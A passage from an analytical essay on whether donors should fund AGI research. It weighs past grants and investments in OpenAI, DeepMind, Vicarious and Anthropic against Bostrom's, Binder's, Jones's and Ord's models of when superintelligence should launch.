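Open Philanthropy (2017), the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, explained why it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support for the whole organisation instead. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with another board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more alignment research, closer study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

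Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It wanted to be close to one of the few groups that were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society profoundly), employed top researchers and were advancing the field. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit well. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

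In the donor's argument, this grant was a bet on lowering the chance of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy did not estimate T, and its write-up does not discuss whether $30 million might bring AGI closer, although it describes most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art. This is a serious gap, because a grant made to gain influence over a laboratory also funds the laboratory's research.

Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to decide which laboratories were worth being close to. The ties gave the people involved several reasons to think well of the grant. They don't show that Open Philanthropy's judgement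 was wrong, and it turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance.

Open Philanthropy also listed in advance the questions it would ask when it reviewed the grant, and some can now be answered. One was whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups. OpenAI clearly is. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026.

It is much harder to say whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". A former board member of Vicarious reviewed correspondence from the time, discussed the grant with Karnofsky, and later gave a short account in an online discussion. The former board member said that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but added that any one director's effect is difficult to establish.

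Some defenders of the grant cited OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over the next four years. But Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, and OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and the amount that laboratories used for training was growing about fourfold each year.

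In 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI's leaders about the risks. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei left OpenAI, and the following year he and several former colleagues, including Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. On paper the nonprofit's board had full authority over the company, but it could not enforce its decision when the chief executive, the staff and the investors all opposed it.

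In deciding whether to renew the grant, Open Philanthropy wanted to know if OpenAI was "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks", or if its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. People who know OpenAI well still disagree about this. In a later interview, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall and thought it had set some important precedents. He also stressed that the purpose of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit arm and accepted Microsoft's first investment, but it is not publicly known whether he improved those decisions.

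### Whether OpenAI would have found the money anyway

OpenAI had launched fifteen months before the grant, so the dispute is about what it would have done with $30 million less. The former Vicarious director thought OpenAI would most likely have set up its for-profit arm and raised commercial money sooner, or else its original funders would have given more.

If that is right, T is close to zero and could be negative. OpenAI received about $130 million in donations over roughly four years, so the grant equaled almost a year of donations. It may have delayed the search for investors, and the much larger sums that paid for OpenAI's biggest models, by up to a year.

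A critic in the same discussion answered that OpenAI needed an impressive result before Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and that the grant made OpenAI more likely to get one before running out of money. He compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an outstanding result.

Suppose OpenAI could afford 100 draws without the grant. Its chance of at least one outstanding result would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The grant pays for 30 more draws and raises the chance by about 9.5 percentage points, to about 73%. If an outstanding result at OpenAI made AGI arrive a year sooner, the neglected-path formula gives T = 0.095 × 365, which is about 35 days.

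The result is very different if OpenAI could have called on the whole $1 billion pledge. With 1,000 draws, it would have been almost certain to succeed even without 30 more, and those 30 would have brought AGI about six minutes sooner.

These inputs are only illustrative, but with them the estimate depends heavily on whether the rest of the pledge was available. There is some reason to doubt that it was, since most of the money never arrived and Musk was threatening to stop paying within six months of the grant. By then, the founders also believed they needed far more than donors would give.

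The former Vicarious director replied that investors do not wait for one outstanding result. At Vicarious, it had been enough for someone to get excited about the story and see smaller milestones. OpenAI would also have needed only another $30 million to replace the grant, which is much easier to raise than $1 billion.

The court record gives this reply some support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, passed OpenAI's launch announcement to colleagues the day after its founding, and Microsoft was giving it discounted computing by 2016. A laboratory with those connections and well-known founders could probably have found $30 million elsewhere. It is less clear that Microsoft would have invested $1 billion a year earlier, when OpenAI had less to show. The grant therefore probably had little direct effect, and nobody can be sure whether it sped up or delayed AGI.

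The indirect effects may have been larger. One person who thought well of the grant believed the money hardly mattered compared with the people who joined OpenAI because they were worried about AI risk. He guessed that these people had brought AGI forward by six months to three years, though he did not think most of them had joined because of the grant. If the grant's implicit endorsement accounted for even 1% of that effect, it brought AGI two to eleven days closer. The guess is very loose, but it shows why donors should count a grant's indirect effects as well as what the money buys.

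The most forceful early criticism, Ben Hoffman's 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, also concerned indirect effects. Hoffman argued that donors worried about AI risk had paid for the thing most likely to make it worse. If OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, OpenAI's existence took away DeepMind's comfortable lead and made a race between them more likely, and publishing the results would help other competitors too. If the research was not relevant, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from the people working on the real problem. Hoffman noted that the $30 million was more than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined, and that Karnofsky would now spend much of his limited time on OpenAI.

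Several readers disputed the post's facts. One wrote that DeepMind had never been the only such laboratory, since Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were older than OpenAI, and Microsoft and Baidu probably counted too. Another thought DeepMind had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because its program AlphaGo alarmed governments across Asia by beating the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. A third argued that a laboratory doing excellent research could persuade other researchers to take safety seriously, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had struggled to do.

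Hoffman's worry about a race seems more justified now than it did in 2017. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google hurried to release a rival and other companies greatly increased their spending. But his critics also had a point, because Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, in June 2017, and several companies had the means to build on it. OpenAI probably made the race start earlier, perhaps by a year or two, but that was the work of the whole organisation, so any single donor deserves only a small part of the credit or blame.

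### Investments in DeepMind, Vicarious and Anthropic

DeepMind was a company from the start. Shane Legg founded it in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and its early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Musk later said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a return. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the early investors lost whatever influence their shares had given them. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as part of the sale, and later spent several years trying, without success, to win more legal independence from Google.

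The sale helps explain why OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. Both times, people unhappy with the leading laboratory started another one, which raised far more money than the early backers of the previous one had put up. This is crowding in on a very large scale, but the early backers had not planned it and some regretted it.

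Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, took an early stake in Vicarious. Vicarious remained a pure research laboratory for most of its life and went through many rounds of funding. It later turned to robotics, and the small amount of revenue this brought in made investors value it less. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022 for about $100 million. People had feared that Vicarious would set off a wave of AGI projects, but the wave came from other laboratories using other methods. The stake probably had no effect on when AGI arrives.

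Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round in 2021, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million for non-voting shares. A critic later suggested to Tallinn that Anthropic would have been harder to start without him and Moskovitz. Tallinn disagreed because he thought well-known AI founders have no trouble finding money, so the company would have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thought the founders had chosen investors who shared their concerns because they wanted to limit the role of venture capital's profit motive. He said such investors might have helped with early recruiting, but he was not sure.

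If Tallinn is right, his investment replaced other investors' money almost dollar for dollar and had almost no direct effect on when AGI arrives. He has an interest in believing this, because he made a large profit and would otherwise share responsibility for speeding up a technology he considers dangerous. But the critic largely came to agree that Anthropic could have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

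Tallinn's policy is, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so his reason for investing does not depend on speeding up AI. He expects safety work to need more money if AI advances quickly. He does about half of his giving through a fund that made grants of $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. A donor to OpenAI's nonprofit could not do the same, because a gift produces no proceeds. But an investor's fortune depends on the success of a company the investor may later need to criticise.

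That worried Tallinn too. Before he invested, he discussed with Yudkowsky and a colleague whether his name would signal approval of Anthropic. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had refused, though he accepted that the difference might still emerge. He said the funders he works with often discuss how hard it is to tell whether a grant or investment does good or harm.

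### What the cases show about speed and control

The cases suggest that mission-driven money had little direct effect on the date of AGI when a laboratory had famous founders and other interested investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did and DeepMind probably did. The larger effects seem to have come from the people a laboratory attracted and the rivals it provoked, and neither formula for T includes these effects.

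Even the higher estimates would not apply to a gift made now. The 2017 Open Philanthropy grant made up nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI ever received. The same $30 million given in 2026 would bring AGI about 22 minutes sooner under the share method, on the most favourable assumption about returns.

The evidence about control is more plentiful and more discouraging. Funders had influence as long as the laboratory needed their money. In 2017 Musk could still get promises from the other founders by threatening to stop paying, but he no longer had that power once Microsoft was investing billions. DeepMind's investors lost their say when Google bought the company. The $124 million Anthropic raised in its first round is less than 0.1% of what it has raised since. Better contract terms might have helped in some of these cases, but a donor should not expect a board seat or the founders'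 good intentions to last.

These laboratories are also a poor basis for estimating a new project's chances, because people remember them for their success. Suppose mission-driven funders had backed 60 small AGI projects since 2000 and three had become leaders in the field. A donor who studied only those three would conclude that such projects nearly always succeed, when the true rate was 5%. Nobody has compiled a full list of these projects, which would include Goertzel's OpenCog and many that ended without anyone writing about them.

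A less obvious bias affects the estimate of what the money changed. The laboratories that became famous had exceptional founders and good timing, which would have attracted other funders too. So any one donor's money often made the least difference to the most important laboratories. A gift may have made more difference to an obscure project that nobody else would fund, but few obscure projects had any effect on the date of AGI.

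A fair test would resemble the study of medical grants near the funding cut-off. It would require a record of what happened to the AGI projects that mission-driven funders nearly backed. If most of the promising ones soon found money elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that gifts to such projects change very little. Funders could compile this record from their own files, but none appears to have published one.

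## Valuing an earlier arrival for people now alive

In the donor's argument, B is the benefit of AGI arriving one day earlier. Its size depends on whose interests the donor counts. On the person-affecting view, the donor counts only the interests of people who exist now. On the impersonal view, the donor counts all future lives, regardless of who those people turn out to be.

Acceleration looks best on the person-affecting view, which holds that ethics is about improving people's lives and not about creating more of them. On this view, speed matters because people alive today will miss the benefits if AGI comes too late for them. The view need not be selfish, since a donor who holds it may care a great deal about eight billion strangers.

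### The deaths that come with waiting

In 2023, when others were calling for a moratorium on AI development, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the harm that caution could do. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. Every year five million families lose a child under the age of five. There are only tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, so many useful research questions go unstudied. AGI could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers, all better than any human. Piper argued that if people would cure cancer in 2200 without AGI, there is a good chance that AGI could do it within years of arriving.

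Some readers thought she had overestimated the gain, because medicine also depends on trials and factories. Scientists designed the covid vaccines quickly, but testing, making and distributing them took far longer. But even if trials take five years after AGI arrives, a donor who brings AGI forward by a day still brings the medicine forward by a day. People who die during those five years would not benefit from the medicine in either case.

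Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living for more than a few years. She still wanted slower development, because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. A donor therefore needs some way to weigh the number of deaths per day against that risk.

### Launching now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to value an earlier arrival for people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play is safe, while everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

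His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

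(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%.

The general condition also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without AGI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The threshold rises to 98.6% if life after AGI is twice as good as life now, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

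The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AGI adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33.3%. Quality of life then matters much more, and the threshold would be 66.7% if life were twice as good and 93.3% if it were ten times as good.

A donor cannot use these thresholds directly, because no gift decides whether AGI arrives now or never. A gift can only move the date.

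### Choosing a date

Bostrom's next model treats the launch date as a choice between two kinds of risk. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe while the world waits for AGI. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of AGI itself ends in catastrophe. Waiting exposes people to more background risk, but gives safety researchers time to reduce the transition risk. If the transition risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

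t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. (The rate r is a continuous one, so a fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.)

Suppose the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% today, 9.4 years if it starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

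The formula also gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting, (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, that level is about 19%, whatever the starting risk. If it removes 50% a year, the level is 3%, because even a short wait removes much of the risk. If it removes only 1% a year, people should launch at a risk of 69%, because most of them would die before the risk fell much further. The wait is longest when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. It is 58 years for a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, and people should never launch if a 99% risk doesn't fall at all.

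Bostrom then adds three refinements.

- **Discounting** gives less weight to benefits further in the future. At 3% a year, the distant centuries of a long life count for very little, while dying soon still counts almost in full. The best date moves later.
- **Quality of life** moves the date earlier if life after AGI is better. It also changes the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting moves the date earlier too.
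- **Diminishing value** means that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live to 30 than to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. This moves the date later.

The table gives the best wait when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row includes the refinements from the rows above it.

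| Model | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after AGI | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If life after AGI were ten times as good instead of twice as good, the wait in the third row would fall from 6.7 years to 4.1 years. No improvement in quality of life, however large, would bring it below about 3.6 years, because people must survive the launch to benefit.

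Launching on the best date in these models can still be very dangerous. In the last row, a risk that starts at 50% is still 21% at launch. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best wait is 4.4 years and the risk at launch is 48%.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the same two kinds of risk and concluded that people who think only of their own survival should accept more danger than humanity as a whole. This is probably because a person's yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction, so a person has more to lose by waiting. Even for humanity, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential),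 because a technique that makes AGI somewhat safer could lead a selfish actor to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

### Priority to the worst off

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or miserable should want an earlier launch of AGI than people who are young and comfortable. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose if AGI goes wrong. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, which Bostrom considers as a possible reason for them to wait longer, but this only narrows the gap.

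The view that a life is complete at about 70 has the opposite effect. On this view, centuries of extra life add little, and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people who don't want extra years are usually imagining frail ones. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

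The argument from priority assumes that the worst off would receive the new treatments. Critics doubt this because many poor people still die of curable diseases. Suppose only a tenth of people gained 1,400-year lives and everyone else gained nothing. Average life expectancy would still be 176 years and the go/no-go threshold would still be 77%, even though nine in ten people would be risking their lives only for the benefit of the rest.

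### What one day is worth

All these models use a death rate that is too high for judging a short delay. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but in a world of eight billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year. The true number, based on Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, is about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a delay of a year or two would cause less than a third as many deaths as the models imply.

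With today's death rate, and safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, this correction lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19% to about 6%. The rule for when to stop waiting still holds if the death rate changes over time, as long as m₀ is the rate at that moment. If the risk starts at 20%, the correction lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years, even after allowing for the rise in the death rate as today's population ages.

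The true death rate also gives an estimate of B. If AGI would give another 1,400 years to each of the 170,000 people who die on a given day, one day of earlier arrival is worth 238 million years of life. A 20% chance that the launch kills everyone lowers this to 190 million. If AGI would give each of them only 20 more years, the day is worth 3.4 million years before allowing for that risk.

Under the share method, $1 billion might bring AGI half a day sooner, which would let about 85,000 more people live to see it. This would be a very large benefit if the gift added no risk and the treatments reached everyone, but the donor would have to show that both conditions hold.

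### Reaching AGI and then pausing

Bostrom's fuller model separates building AGI from launching it, which we have so far treated as a single event. Phase 1 runs from today until AGI exists, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before wide deployment. A donor who pays for faster research shortens only Phase 1.

He expects safety work to speed up sharply once AGI exists, then soon slow down. During Phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research.

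In one of his scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. In Phase 2 the yearly rate jumps to 70% for about four months, then drops to 25% for a year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured anything like them.

At these rates, one month at the start of the pause removes about 10% of the remaining risk, while one month of Phase 1 removes less than 1%. Bostrom therefore thinks small changes to the pause probably matter more than small changes to Phase 1. He also thinks the pause may be easier to change, because company leaders or governments could choose to pause, while technical difficulty and competition largely determine how long Phase 1 lasts.

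If Phase 1 has to last five years, the best pause in this scenario is about four months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and three years for 80%. Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well.

- With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 entirely and then pause for 1.3 years.
- With a starting risk of 50%, it is to skip Phase 1 and then pause for 4.1 years. AGI launches about two years earlier than it would have otherwise, with a risk of about 19% instead of 15%.
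- With a starting risk of 80%, being able to shorten Phase 1 does not change the best launch date.

Speeding up research can therefore be the best policy even when the risk is high. But part of the time saved in Phase 1 goes to a longer pause, when safety work achieves more. Skipping Phase 1 and launching without a pause would still carry a 50% risk in the second case.

No donor can remove five years of research, so the effect of a small speedup matters more. Suppose a gift slightly shortens Phase 1 without speeding up safety work or changing the length of the pause. Without discounting, the gift raises life expectancy only if the risk at launch is below (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), the same threshold as before. Here r is the rate of safety progress in Phase 1, because that is the phase the gift shortens.

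| Risk removed each year in Phase 1 | Highest launch risk at Bostrom's death rate | Highest launch risk at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 40% |
| 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the risk is about 30% when AGI first exists and 15% after a pause of 1.3 years. At Bostrom's death rate the limit is 19%, so a faster Phase 1 helps people now alive if the pause takes place and harms them on average if it doesn't. At today's death rate the limit is 6%, so a faster Phase 1 harms them on average with or without the pause.

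If the starting risk is only 5%, the speedup helps at either death rate, with or without the pause. A donor's estimate of the risk can therefore matter more than anything else in the model.

A donor cannot count on a pause. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to give up some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A pause of more than a year would therefore require competitors to wait too. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and a gift for faster research pays only for the first part.

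Safety tests would make the pause more useful. In another version of the model, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the new system is and starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, and the system's chance of failing equals its risk at the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

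In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI already existed, testing would shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing can therefore delay launch or bring it forward, and it helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

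### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Bostrom's models are mainly about longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, studies the benefit of higher incomes. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total welfare and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth. The AI carries the same chance of causing extinction every year it runs. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate far more total risk.

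An example with invented numbers shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose the AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people today value a year of life at six times their annual income. A planner who cares only about the final level of income should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times annual income. After that, another 10% of income no longer makes up for a 1% chance of extinction.

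If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, that point comes after 40 years, and the total risk is 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it comes after four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4%. The two cases differ only in how much rich people gain from becoming richer, which economists disagree about.

Lower death rates raise the risk worth accepting because the planner is then weighing years of life gained against years of life lost. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years from 40 to 80, people now alive would break even at a total risk of 50%, even if they placed no value on extra income. A donor who hopes mainly for prosperity should therefore accept much less risk than one who hopes mainly for longer lives.

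### Objections and replies

The 97% figure has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic pointed out that if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The go/no-go model therefore counts such a launch as an improvement, though almost everyone would consider it an atrocity.

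Bostrom replied that he did not mean the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of the relevant considerations. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The critic answered that the later models still justify taking large risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%.

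The critic then asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this modest concern for future people would roughly double the wait, from 9.4 years to almost 20, and lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Others objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst possible outcome. He suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than his thresholds imply, because some or all might survive it. His critics replied that survivors might live in permanent servitude, either to the AI or to the people who control it. The go/no-go threshold of 97% assumes that failure kills everyone quickly. If half of all failures instead left everyone alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as success would be good, the threshold would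 fall to about 65%, which is still high.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom has left out most of what people want. He guesses that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people now alive also care about future generations and want humanity to continue. A person-affecting view that counts people's preferences as well as their welfare would have to include that wish.

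Bostrom's paper discusses concern for other people, but only for those now alive. He thinks the effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. In later exchanges, he added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. This spending pattern is good evidence that most people value future generations less than their own. But it does not show that they are indifferent to human extinction, and even slight concern about extinction changes the best launch date considerably.

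Häggström also calls Bostrom's statement that he is exploring only one perspective a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while policymakers act on it. In the comments under the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or the one he would endorse overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and therefore worth studying separately. When a commenter predicted that people would use the paper as vague support for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He says the paper does not on its own support any particular policy, so a donor who cited it as a reason to fund AGI research would be using it as the commenter predicted.

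Consent is a separate problem, because surgeons ask their patients before operating but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom did not answer him directly, but he replied to a commenter who had raised a similar point. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but an analysis of the risks can still help them make it. He thought one could study the consequences of each choice without settling who should choose.

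That is a fair defence of the paper as research, but a weaker defence of a donor, who would act on the analysis and so help make the choice for everyone else.

Bostrom's critics also complained that he had neglected other ways to live longer. Researchers might slow ageing without AGI, or preserve people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. The go/no-go model leaves out both possibilities. If people now alive had a 10% chance of living 1,400 years without AGI, their life expectancy without it would be 176 years instead of 40, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 87%. With a 30% chance, the threshold would fall to 68%.

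Bostrom examines what would happen if death rates fell sharply for other reasons once AGI existed. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.1 years. He also says it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. His critics replied that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models the pace of safety work in great detail.

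He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would be a good reason to wait longer for AGI. But he noted that longevity research has been slow so far and that very few people have signed up for brain preservation, which may already work. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

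## Valuing an earlier arrival for future generations

On the impersonal view, a person born in a million years counts as much as a person alive today. The deaths that come with waiting for AGI still matter, but today's eight billion people are a tiny share of everyone who might ever live. The value of an earlier arrival therefore depends mostly on how it changes the length and quality of humanity's future.

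### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives the world loses by delaying advanced technology. A civilisation that had spread through space could use starlight that now goes unused to support happy lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. If a new population of that size lives each century, the loss is more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

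Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. The number of lives is so large partly because the civilisation could last for billions of years, so a short delay loses almost none of its value. If the civilisation would last a billion years, a delay of one year loses a billionth of its value. A rise of one percentage point in the chance that it never exists loses a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk, and thought that even the slightest effect on that risk would outweigh any effect on timing.

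The same reasoning simplifies the donor's inequality, T × B − R × L > A. Let D be the number of days the future civilisation would last. If each day is worth about the same, the loss from catastrophe is L = B × D, so the benefit of speed exceeds the added risk only if

R < T ÷ D.

Under the share method, a $1 billion gift might bring AGI half a day sooner. If D is a billion years, the gift does harm if it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 730 billion. A larger future population doesn't relax this limit, because it raises B and L equally.

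If the future is shorter, reducing risk justifies less delay. Suppose a donor discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year, or expects humanity to face a 0.1% risk of extinction every year forever. The future is then worth only about 1,000 years of steady welfare, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of ten years instead of ten million. With a discount or annual extinction risk of 1%, it justifies a delay of one year. Bostrom accepted that his conclusion would hold under some discounting, but the size of the discount clearly matters. Even so, a year is hundreds of times longer than any speedup that $1 billion is likely to buy.

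### Moving all of history forward

Bostrom's comparison treats an earlier start as a small gain. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord questions whether it is a gain at all. He imagines a burst of progress that puts and keeps science, the economy, culture and moral norms a year ahead of where they would have been. He uses the framework from his *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, which plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and treats the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left.

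The result depends on what eventually ends humanity. Suppose a year of humanity's existence is worth 1 unit today and will be worth 10 units by the time humanity ends.

- If an outside event such as an asteroid strike fixes the end date, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains another worth 10. The future improves by 9 units.
- If progress itself brings the end, for example through a weapon that someone will eventually invent and use, the end also comes a year sooner. Humanity skips a year worth 1 and gets nothing in return.

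With these invented figures, a donor should expect a gain unless there is more than a 90% chance that the end moves too. But the gain is worth only nine present-day years. If the future lasts a billion years, a very small change in the risk of catastrophe would matter more.

Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever. In those models, reaching each stage of progress earlier always leaves further stages to reach. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each year borrows benefits from the next and the debt never falls due. An economist could reply that society values the near future more than the distant future, but Ord finds it troubling to defend progress by saying that people don't care about whoever eventually bears the loss.

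He does not claim that progress is bad, and his argument does not show that stagnation would be better. He leaves open which kind of ending is more likely. He also accepts that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, known as differential technological development, could make humanity last longer. But if advancing everything does harm while advancing some parts does good, advancing the remaining parts must do even more harm, which is awkward for advocates of progress in general.

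A gift for AGI research speeds up one technology without speeding up the laws, institutions and safety research around it. Ord's argument is about a uniform advance, so it doesn't establish whether the gift is good. The donor needs to know whether having AGI sooner, with everything else on its old schedule, would make humanity's future longer or shorter.

### When humanity should stop waiting

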